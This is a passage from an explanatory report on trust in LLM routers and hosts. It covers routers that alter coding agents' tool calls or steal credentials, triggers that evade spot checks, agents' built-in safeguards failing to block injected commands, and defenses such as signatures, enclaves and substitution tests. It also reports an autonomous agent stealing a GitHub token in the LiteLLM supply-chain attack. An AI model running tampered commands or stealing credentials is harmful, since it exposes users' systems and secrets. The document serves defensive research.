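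2. The agent sends the conversation, the list of tools and the key that the router issued to her. The router decrypts all of it.
3. The router checks her key, picks a provider account and adds that account's key to the request. It then opens a second TLS connection, to the provider, and sends the request on.
4. The provider replies with a tool call, for example to install a missing package. The router decrypts the reply and counts the tokens for billing.
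5. The router encrypts the reply for the first connection and sends it to the agent, which runs the command.

The prompt, the answer and the tool calls are in plain text on the router's machine between the two connections, and so are any passwords in files the agent has read.

Before the fifth step, the operator could swap two letters in the package's name, so that the agent installs an attacker's package from the usual repository. The altered tool call is still correctly formatted. The TLS check also succeeds, because it verifies only that the message did not change after the router sent it.

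The developer can't check for tampering by sending the same request directly to the provider, because a model often answers differently the second time. If the package name looks wrong, the router may have changed it or the model may have invented it. To tell which, the agent needs the provider's signature on the response, which the router can't forge. Without it, the developer can judge whether a command looks dangerous but not whether the model wrote it.

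Users may not be able to detect the attack from the finished work either. Fu and colleagues inserted one malicious tool call into each run of a coding agent and measured how often the agent still completed its task. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with a Kimi and a Qwen model. An agent can therefore complete a task, such as repairing a build, and run the attacker's command in the same session.

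### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic study of malicious routers. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, they ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox, let it execute every tool call, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs.

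The researchers also planted credentials in the traffic. Some were keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that would trigger an alert if used. Another was the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) | All (428) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) | 9 (2.1%) |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 (0.5%) | 2 (0.5%) |
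| Planted AWS key used after passing through | 0 | 17 (4.3%) | 17 (4.0%) |
| Planted cryptocurrency taken | 0 | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.2%) |

These numbers aren't evidence that paid routers are safer. One case among only 28 routers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. If paid routers misused AWS keys as often as free ones, there would still be a 30% chance of seeing no case among 28.

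The 2.1% figure is probably an undercount for this sample. Liu and colleagues counted a router only if it changed a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled, and they could have missed routers whose triggers they never set off. They also can't always tell who was responsible, because a router may pass requests to another reseller, and that reseller could have altered the command or taken the key.

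The 2.1% figure is weak evidence about established commercial routers. Liu and colleagues mention OpenRouter and LiteLLM as background but tested neither, and they left out enterprise and invitation-only services. Most of the routers in the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of the free ones. There is reason to expect better behavior from a well-known company with large customers, because it has much more to lose than an anonymous seller who can quickly open a new shop after getting caught, but nobody has run the same test on such companies. The figure is also a share of routers rather than of requests, and the nine routers it counts may carry a lot of traffic or almost none.

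### What the decoys attracted

A router can also expose its customers even if its operator means no harm. Liu and colleagues tested this by leaking one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators trade access. Others used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, some of them in more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or somebody else had picked up the key.

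In a second experiment, the researchers set up poorly protected decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses. Other operators then began sending their customers' requests through the decoys, which processed about 2 billion tokens. The traffic contained 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions, from 398 projects or machines.

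The researchers could have changed the commands in every one of those sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the user had turned off approval prompts, so the agent would have run an altered command immediately. That percentage comes from people whose requests reached a decoy, and Codex users in general may be more careful. But none of these people had chosen the decoy or could see that their requests went there.

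### Why spot checks miss

A cautious customer might test a router before trusting it. Suppose the router alters 1% of requests at random. Each test request then has a 99% chance of coming back unaltered, and the chance that 100 independent ones all do is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So she would miss the problem more than a third of the time. She would need 299 requests to bring that down to 5%, or nearly 3,000 if the router altered one request in a thousand.

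Real routers can be harder to catch than this, because they don't have to choose requests at random. One of the two routers with triggers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered commands only in sessions without approval prompts, and only on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go. If the first router counted requests separately for each account, a tester could send 40 requests from each of 100 new accounts and find nothing wrong. Testing the second router only on Python projects would not have exposed it, no matter how many were used. Even if a router passes a thorough test, its operator can change the software the next day.

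### What users can do on their own

The remedies differ in who has to act and in whether they protect secrets as well as commands.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Altered tool calls | Stolen prompts and passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | User | Blocks those that break its rules | No protection |
| Anomaly screening | User | Flags those that look unusual | No protection |
| Log | User | Helps to trace them afterwards | Shows which passwords to replace |
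| Review by a second model | User | Blocks some | No protection |
| Provider signature | Provider and agent software | Reveals any change to what the signature covers | No protection |
| Attested router | Router operator and user | Prevents the operator from making them | Hides the text, but not its length or timing |

Fu and colleagues inserted 400 malicious tool calls into recorded sessions on three programming tasks and delivered them to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The agents' built-in protections blocked none of the calls, even in the more restrictive modes tested. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but in this experiment the restriction was only an instruction to the model, so a command added after the model had replied could still run. Some agents send risky commands to a model for review, but those requests went through the same router. The experiments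 excluded modes in which a person approves each command, so they don't show whether a person would have caught the malicious calls.

A policy gate is a fixed set of rules that the agent software applies before running a command. Liu and colleagues tested one that blocks any download from a website, or installation of a package, that isn't on an approved list. It blocked all 1,000 malicious commands in their test and 1% of the harmless ones. But every attack got through when they assumed that the attacker knew about the gate and could put the malicious file on an approved website.

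A similar list in Fu's experiments stopped only 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. Much of the difference comes from the choice of attacks. Liu's were downloads and installations, which such a gate is designed to catch, while 123 of Fu's 400 wrote or edited files, which may involve neither a website nor a package. Fu's figures are probably closer to what a user could expect against varied attacks, though they too depend on the mix the researchers chose. Between 30% and 44% of the calls the list blocked were harmless.

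Anomaly screening scores each command by how unusual it looks. Liu and colleagues' version flagged 89% of plain alterations but only about half of those that swapped a package name or depended on a trigger. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless commands, or about 13 false alarms a day for an agent making 200 calls. When they tuned it to flag only 1% of harmless commands, it caught 43.5% of plain alterations and almost none of the package swaps.

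A log doesn't stop an attack, but if a router turns out to be malicious, the log shows which commands and passwords passed through it. Each entry takes only about 1.26 kilobytes.

A second model can also review each command. In Fu's tests, four different reviewers stopped between 39% and 64% of the malicious calls. The reviewers connected directly to their providers, because a router could have changed their verdicts too. This makes the method awkward for people who use a router because they can't reach a provider directly.

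None of these measures stops a router from copying what it reads. Users can reduce that risk by keeping passwords out of the files an agent opens and by giving the agent keys that work for only one task.

### Signed answers

Liu and colleagues want providers to sign each tool call, as mail servers sign outgoing email, so that the recipient can detect changes. According to Crosley, the signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its inputs, the reason the model stopped, and a random number from the user's software. The random number would prevent a router from reusing an old answer. The user's software would check the signature before running anything.

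That list doesn't include the user's request, which seems a serious omission. A router could add "install this package" to the prompt, and the provider, unaware of the change, would sign the resulting tool call. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) avoids this by having the provider sign a hash of the request together with a hash of the answer. If the router has changed the request, the signed hash of the request won't match the one the user's software computes.

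Answers that arrive in pieces need more work, since a router could drop or reorder pieces without altering any of them. Guan's scheme links them in a chain of hashes:

*c*ᵢ = hash(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *h*ᵢ)

Here *h*ᵢ is the hash of piece *i* together with its position, and the chain starts from a value computed from the request. The provider signs the final value, which changes if any piece is missing, extra or misplaced. This final signature doesn't protect an agent that acts before the last piece arrives, so the provider can also sign checkpoints along the way. It is simpler for the agent to wait for the final signature before it runs a command.

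Signatures also cause problems for honest routers that convert answers from one company's format to another's or remove sensitive text, because any such change breaks the provider's signature. Guan would let a trusted router sign a record of each change, but the user would then have to trust the router again for that part of the answer. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes that the protection depends on which parts are signed and on whose signatures the user's software accepts. Even a valid signature from the provider wouldn't prove which weights produced the answer, or that the provider hadn't added hidden instructions.

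No major provider appears to sign its answers yet. meawoppl (2026) wrote in March that every major laboratory could do so and none had. Liu and colleagues knew of none in April, and Flores (2026) was still proposing a standard for signing in August, in *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*. His document is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone can make, so it doesn't mean that the organization has adopted the idea. Customers have asked for signatures on OpenAI's forum, in posts such as *Feature Request*. These sources are all outsiders, and a provider could have started a private trial without their knowledge.

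At least one small provider does sign its answers. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* states that every answer from its EigenAI service carries a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. EigenAI joins the four without separators, so only someone who already knows the prompt, such as the customer who wrote it, can tell from the signature where the prompt ends and the answer begins. There is also software for checking signatures, such as the library *llm sign*, which has a mode for providers that don't sign.

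### Sealing the router

Signatures leave the prompt readable and depend on the providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with AEGIS, which moves part of the router into an enclave where the router's operator can't read the text.

A small program on the developer's machine sends her request only after remote attestation has shown that the enclave is running the code she approved. The enclave decrypts the request, passes the text unchanged to the provider over a second TLS connection, and returns the reply unchanged. The rest of the router runs outside the enclave and checks her account, picks which provider account to use, and counts tokens for billing. It can choose a provider from a list built into the enclave's code, but it can't supply any other address.

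The code that handles the text is 851 lines long, so a customer could realistically have somebody read it. Xie and colleagues also compared the two systems using a broader count, which gave 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. To test whether the code is easy to check, they planted ten faults in it, one at a time. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. This is encouraging, but someone writing malicious code would hide it better than a researcher planting test faults.

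AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. An ordinary router running the same code adds 3.7, so the enclave accounts for 2.0. The delay grows to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 for a 4-megabyte one, still much less than the second or so a model takes to reply. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked every kind of attack that Liu and colleagues described. Setting an attack to start only on a certain trigger doesn't help the operator, who can no longer see the text.

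The guarantee assumes that the provider and the model aren't malicious, because AEGIS would deliver a malicious tool call from either one unchanged. It also assumes that somebody competent has read the code and that the enclave hardware is secure. The prototype runs on Amazon's servers, so the router's operator can't easily tamper with the chip, but customers have to trust Amazon. They also have to trust the organizations that issue web certificates, since a false certificate could let someone pose as the provider.

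The operator still sees each message's length and timing, the account used and the number of tokens. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the operator is unusually well placed to reconstruct text from the sizes of the encrypted pieces, because it can use its own accounts to collect training examples for a reconstruction model. Padding the pieces to a standard size would make this harder, but AEGIS doesn't do it yet. The operator can also refuse requests or interrupt them, though the user's software would detect an incomplete answer.

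AEGIS does not convert formats, and it is better suited to forwarding requests than to choosing among models. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) proposes a more flexible enclave router. The customer specifies which providers, models and backups she accepts, the router chooses among them, and a signed record shows which one it used. This requires more of the router's logic to run inside the enclave, so there is more code to check.

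Both designs need the operator's cooperation, and an operator who profits from stolen keys has no reason to cooperate. The operator of a commercial router with large customers might, if those customers made attestation a condition of buying. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues for introducing such protections in stages that each bring an immediate benefit, because detection alone can't solve the problem. Until these protections are in place, a customer has no technical way to tell whether an operator is reading their traffic if the operator hasn't yet used what it read.

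## Is the model that answers the one that was named?

Routers and hosts can both answer with a different model, or a different version of the model, from the one the customer named. This is called model substitution. A customer can sometimes show that it has happened, but can almost never rule it out.

### Motives and innocent explanations

The usual motive is cost. The replacement may be a smaller model, an older release, a quantized copy or a model from another company. If it costs a fifth as much to run, using it for every request cuts the host's costs by 80%, but customers may notice. Using it for one request in ten saves only 8%, and no single answer gives it away. A host may also switch models because the right one is overloaded, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

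Honest hosts also give answers that differ from the developer's. They choose the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and may penalize repeated words or add a system prompt without telling anyone. Some routers shorten long conversations, according to *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), so the right model receives only part of the conversation. Bugs can also cause differences. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that LM Studio's server ignored the requested model name when only one model was running.

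A customer sees only the answers, so she can't easily tell these causes from fraud.

### Asking the model, and giving it an exam

Asking a model what it is is an unreliable way to identify it. Cai and colleagues asked each model 500 times and got at most a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Questions about size or quantization got correct answers less than 5% of the time. A host can also add a system prompt telling the model to give a different name, which usually worked in their tests.

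Benchmarks may not reveal that a host has substituted a cheaper copy of a model, because the copy may perform nearly as well. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. On the science test GPQA, the 8-bit copy scored higher, 33.2% to 29.6%. A large drop in score is stronger evidence of a substitution, but a host that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame the drop on that setting. The host can also recognize published benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

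### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole sets of answers instead of scores. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from a reference she trusts, such as her own copy of the weights. Let *P* be the reference's distribution of answers (how often it gives each possible answer to each prompt) and *Q* the service's. The hypotheses are

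H₀: *P* = *Q*

H₁: *P* ≠ *Q*

The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = *s*(*P*, *P*) + *s*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*s*(*P*, *Q*)

Here *s* is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, one from each source named in the brackets. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they match. If both sources have the same distribution, the MMD should be close to zero.

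Suppose the prompt asks for a color and an animal. The reference returns "blue dog" and "blue cat", and the service returns "red dog" and "red cat". The two answers from each source match in one position, the color. An answer from the reference matches an answer from the service in 0.5 positions on average, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

To check whether that is unusual, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sources and recalculates. There are three ways to split four answers into two pairs, and two of them give an MMD of 1, so the p-value is 2/3. Two answers from each source are therefore too few to show that the sources differ, even if the colors look suspicious.

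With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) for four Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A bug or an undisclosed setting could have the same effect as swapping the model, so this result doesn't show that the company had swapped it.

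### The rank-based uniformity test

Asking the same question ten times is unusual behavior, and a host might notice it. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt only once:

1. The tester sends an ordinary prompt to the service and keeps the answer.
2. Her own copy of the claimed model answers the same prompt 100 times.
3. She gives all 101 answers a score that measures how unexpected their wording is for the claimed model.
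4. She records the share of her 100 answers that score below the service's answer, and calls it *r*.
5. She repeats this for 100 prompts and checks whether the values of *r* are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

To score an answer, the tester ranks every possible next token at each position by its probability under the claimed model, with the most likely token at rank 1. She then averages the logarithms of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer whose three tokens ranked 1, 1 and 8 scores (0 + 0 + 2.08) / 3 ≈ 0.69. If 91 of her 100 answers score lower than the service's and 4 tie with it, she picks *r* at random between 0.91 and 0.95.

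If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere. Another model tends to choose words that the claimed model ranks low, which pushes *r* toward 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness. With the *n* values in ascending order,

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

For four prompts, the ideal values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed values of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give *ω*² ≈ 0.02, which is no cause for suspicion. Values of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give about 0.87, well above the 5% cutoff of roughly 0.44.

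Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test and the MMD test at 100 requests each, averaging each test's statistical power as the share of substituted answers varied from 0% to 100%. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, the rank test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 and the MMD test 0.21 to 0.63. Both tests did poorly against 8-bit copies, with every average below 0.16.

Both tests flagged the same two commercial endpoints for Llama. Their results differed for one Mistral endpoint, where the MMD test detected a difference in every trial and the rank test in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's detection rate fell to 21%.

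### Fingerprints, costs and evasion

Both tests need a reference for the claimed model, and the rank test also needs its weights, so it can't check closed models such as GPT-5. Fingerprinting compares a service's answers with a library of answers from known models, so it can suggest which model is answering. LLMmap, one such tool, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints, though with so few endpoints, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

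| Test | Requests to the service | What the tester needs | How a dishonest host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking its name | A few | Nothing | Tell the model what to answer |
| Benchmark | Dozens to thousands | Scores obtained with the same settings | Send known questions to the real model |
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 | Answers from a trusted reference | Notice the repeated prompts |
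| Rank-based test | 100 | The weights, and 10,000 local answers | Substitute only some answers, chosen to look typical |
| LLMmap fingerprint | At least 24 recommended | A library of known models | Recognize the questions, or train a cheap model to imitate the fingerprint |

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that researchers have already shown that the last of these tricks can work. The rank test is the hardest to spot from outside, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a host that knows the method.

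Comparing a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service also won't detect a change the developer makes to the model without announcing it, because a reseller that forwards requests faithfully will still match. Comparing today's answers with ones saved earlier would reveal the change.

### When only some answers are substituted

If a host uses a different model for 10% of requests, only about 20 of 200 test requests can provide evidence of the substitution. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from the originals. When 20% of the answers came from the copies, the MMD test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest host.

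Log probabilities, which some services return with each token, are a more reliable test. They give the token's probability under the model, and even quantization changes them noticeably. But they vary a little with the hardware and software, and comparing them requires the real model's weights. A host can also stop providing them. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Mistral were among the hosts that returned none.

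The tests become weaker still when they are adjusted to tolerate the settings that honest hosts use. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests to allow for these hosts' temperatures, penalties and system prompts. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected 10% substitution in the main comparisons.

The company's own method works because a setting such as temperature shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model affects only the answers it writes. The tester measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model and finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. She then counts the answers that are still far too surprising at that temperature and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 configurations that do run the claimed model.

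On 26 apparently honest commercial endpoints, the method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. In one of the other three, where the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform, replaced the current one, it missed 10% substitution every time and caught 25% substitution only 7% of the time. These are a company's results for its own method, on mixtures it made itself.

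Whether an endpoint passes can depend on which configurations the test counts as honest. One model's developer applies a repetition penalty at its own endpoint, which passed only because *API-TAIL* included such penalties among the honest settings. Under a stricter test, the developer would have appeared not to be serving its own model.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin estimate how many answers a host has replaced. Their method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases, and counts the answers that look unlike the genuine model's:

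share replaced = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*)

Here *f*, *a* and *q* are the shares of odd-looking answers from the service, the genuine model and the suspected substitute. If *f* is 14%, *a* is 2% and *q* is 42%, the host has replaced about 30% of answers. At that rate of substitution, IRIS detected the substitute 85% of the time for pairs of models that differ enough. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model, a result the researchers attribute to quantization and differences in low-level code. Differences between hosts are therefore normal and are not, by themselves, a sign of fraud.

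*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) likewise compares a suspect service with a trusted one, then looks for the known model that best explains the difference.

### The shadow API audit

A shadow API is a paid service that claims to give access to an official model by an undocumented route. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Most of the researchers behind these papers work in places such as China, where the official services are restricted.

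The researchers audited three popular services between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. LLMmap matched 11 endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one named. It matched another three to the named model, but they differed more than usual from the official version.

False alarms alone are unlikely to explain these results. In a trial on endpoints the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, it would raise about 0.7 false alarms among 24 endpoints. But the trial included only three honest endpoints, and they had none of the changes a reseller might make.

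The 45.83% also includes endpoints where customers didn't necessarily get a cheaper model. Two of the 11 endpoints matched larger models than the ones customers had paid for: GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller gains nothing from that, so a fingerprinting error or careless routing seems more likely than deliberate substitution. Two others matched a newer version of Gemini, and one matched a particular release of the DeepSeek model it claimed to be.

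That leaves six matches to weaker models. Two of these were endpoints sold as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% on the same test. A much stronger model than GLM-4-9B must have answered the mathematics questions, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the service used different models at different times.

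The evidence is strongest when several tests agree, as they did for the model that one service offered as DeepSeek-Reasoner. It matched DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, scored 39 points lower on AIME than the official version, and failed Model Equality Testing on both AIME and GPQA.

The largest fall in accuracy came from a model that passed the fingerprint test. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning turned down or off to save money. The AIME results are evidence against this, because AIME demands more reasoning than MedQA, yet Model Equality Testing found no difference there between any of the three services and Google's. Each service also agreed with Google on almost the same share of MedQA answers, between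 49.57% and 49.65%, which is odd if they are run separately. A common supplier, or shared software that mishandled this kind of question, would explain that similarity at least as well as reduced reasoning.

Price did not predict quality in this sample. One service charged about seven times the official rate for Gemini-2.0-flash and returned answers that matched another model's. Twenty-four endpoints are too few to refute the idea that more expensive services are more faithful, though the paper claims to do so.

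Zhang and colleagues say a fingerprint supports a conclusion about which model is running but doesn't prove it, and that a mismatch doesn't establish the operator's intent. They don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't audit. As with any router, passing a test doesn't guarantee later behavior.

### What this means for research

A paper that reports how GPT-5 behaves may describe another model if its experiments used a shadow API. The audit didn't repeat any of the 187 studies, so we don't know which results are wrong. A paper that compares two methods through the same endpoint could still rank them correctly, provided the model didn't change partway through.

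Safety evaluations are more exposed because they usually make claims about a particular model. The researchers sent Gemini-2.5-flash harmful requests, disguised in a way that often gets past its refusals. The official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness, and the three shadow APIs scored about 0.67. Anyone testing through the shadow APIs would have thought Gemini safer than it is. Errors in the other direction were smaller. In another test, GPT-5-mini's score rose only from 0.02 to 0.04 at one shadow API.

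Zhang and colleagues recommend using official access where possible. Otherwise, they say, researchers should test the endpoint before the study and repeatedly during it, and publish its address, the dates of use and the raw answers. They would also drop any endpoint that fails a single check. That seems too strict for Model Equality Testing, where a missing space can cause a failure. But a failed check should at least delay publication until someone has explained it.

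### Developers who check their hosts

The developer of an open model has its own reason to care how hosts run it, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K2.5, first published a comparison of hosts that focused on tool calls. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* says the aim was to help customers choose a host on performance as well as cost and speed.

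Its successor came out with the Kimi K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users had complained about came from hosts using the wrong settings, such as temperature. The new program has six parts: the first checks that the host enforces the required settings, and the others cover images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release, and says it will maintain a public leaderboard.

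EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the documentation for an outside testing tool, explains how to score the settings check. A correct host rejects every forbidden value and accepts every default one. The tool counts network failures separately, so a crash on an unreliable host isn't counted as a rejection.

This is a good way to find careless hosts, which may well be the more common problem, but it is a weak defense against dishonest ones, who could enforce the right settings while running the wrong model and could recognize the public benchmarks. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it ranks, though it has published the code and outsiders can rerun most of the tests.

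### What an enclave would add

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to customers reliably catches a determined host, and that enclaves offer the strongest protection. A customer could use remote attestation to compare the hash of the loaded weights with the one the developer published. Even an 8-bit copy that answers almost identically would have a different hash. The host also couldn't reserve the real model for test questions, because only the verified enclave could read the customer's requests.

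In their own trial, the enclave cut the output of a server handling 64 requests at once by less than 3%, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive.

The hash of the weights doesn't cover the temperature or the system prompt, so an attested host could still make the mistakes that Moonshot found unless the enclave's measured code also fixed those settings. For a closed model, customers would have to trust the developer to say which hash belongs to which model. A reseller doesn't have a closed model's weights. With a sealed router such as AEGIS, it could prove only that it passed the request to the official provider.

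## How does a compromise spread from one stage to another?

A compromise can spread through stolen passwords and keys, through software that other software installs, and through behavior that one model passes on to another. Attackers combined the first two when they compromised LiteLLM, the open-source router program, in March 2026 and again in October.

### March: from a security scanner to a router

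The March compromise began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to SOCRadar, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub account in late February and took a powerful access token, a string that works like a password. Aqua Security replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some of the stolen access still worked afterwards. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* dates the incomplete replacement to March 1.

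On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service, so projects set to use an older, trusted version got the malicious code too. Only projects that had pinned the add-on by hash would have been safe, because a hash, unlike a label, can't be redirected to different code. The malware copied credentials before the real scan, which then ran normally.

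LiteLLM's build process used a scanner, Trivy, to check LiteLLM's code. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, each build installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two further causes: all the build steps ran in one shared environment, and the credentials for publishing releases were permanently stored there. Trivy could therefore read the token for publishing to PyPI, although it only needed to read LiteLLM's code.

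At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers used that token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. Both contained malware that looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys. The malware in the first version ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM, but in the second it could run even if no program did. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the stolen data went to a web address that resembled the company's own but didn't belong to it.

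Callum McMahon of FutureSearch found the malware because his computer almost stopped responding (InfoQ, 2026). He reported it to PyPI, which quarantined the package so that nobody else could install it. If the malware had run smoothly, it might have stayed available much longer.

LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while other reports give 45. The longer figure is probably closer, because HackerNoon gives an end time of around 11:25, which would make it 46 minutes. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00 UTC, and LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before then without specifying a version to check their systems.

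Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign from Trivy through npm packages and a second security scanner to LiteLLM, and then on March 27 to telnyx, a package for a telephone service. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the compromised LiteLLM and telnyx releases to a token exposed through Trivy. Trend Micro concludes that the attackers weren't specifically targeting AI, but that a router such as LiteLLM is a particularly valuable accidental target because it holds so many keys.

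### Counting the victims

In August, the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files stolen in the March attack. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock traced 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack exposed close to 2,500 organizations.

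CloudSEK's dataset held about 434,000 files, so both companies probably analyzed copies of the same archive, and their estimates don't independently confirm each other if they did. CloudSEK also stresses that it counted exposure, not confirmed breaches. A stolen key may have expired before anyone tried it, or the account it opened may have contained nothing useful.

The true number of organizations could be higher or lower. Many files contain a database password or a cloud key but no company name, so their owners are missing from the count and may not know they need to replace those credentials. Other files point to the wrong owner. In one file, an email address suggested the owner was the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz.

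### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases for a week. It used the time to investigate with two security companies, Mandiant and Veria Labs, and to rebuild its release process from scratch, according to its *v1.83.0*. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes the new process. Security scans run in their own environment, and a separate code repository handles releases, so a compromised scanner should no longer be able to reach the release credentials. Each release uses a short-lived credential from PyPI instead of a stored permanent one. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images and made their version labels unchangeable.

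As a further precaution, only one account could publish a release, and it was tied to a particular laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

These changes dealt with the weaknesses the attackers had used in March. But on May 27, someone at LiteLLM made a mistake outside the release process.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

That mistake was putting a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal deployment of LiteLLM's experimental platform for running AI agents. According to the company's root-cause analysis, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the team spotted the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation but never revoked the master key. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) confirms this account.

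The key still worked 136 days later. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found an access token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, when it should have belonged to an account with limited rights, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then used LiteLLM's automated workflows to steal tokens from two engineers.

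Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. IT-Administrator explains that the company wanted to deliver bug fixes to customers every day. On October 21, the attacker got around the two-person requirement by starting a release with one engineer's token and approving it with the other's, because the software could only check that two accounts were used.

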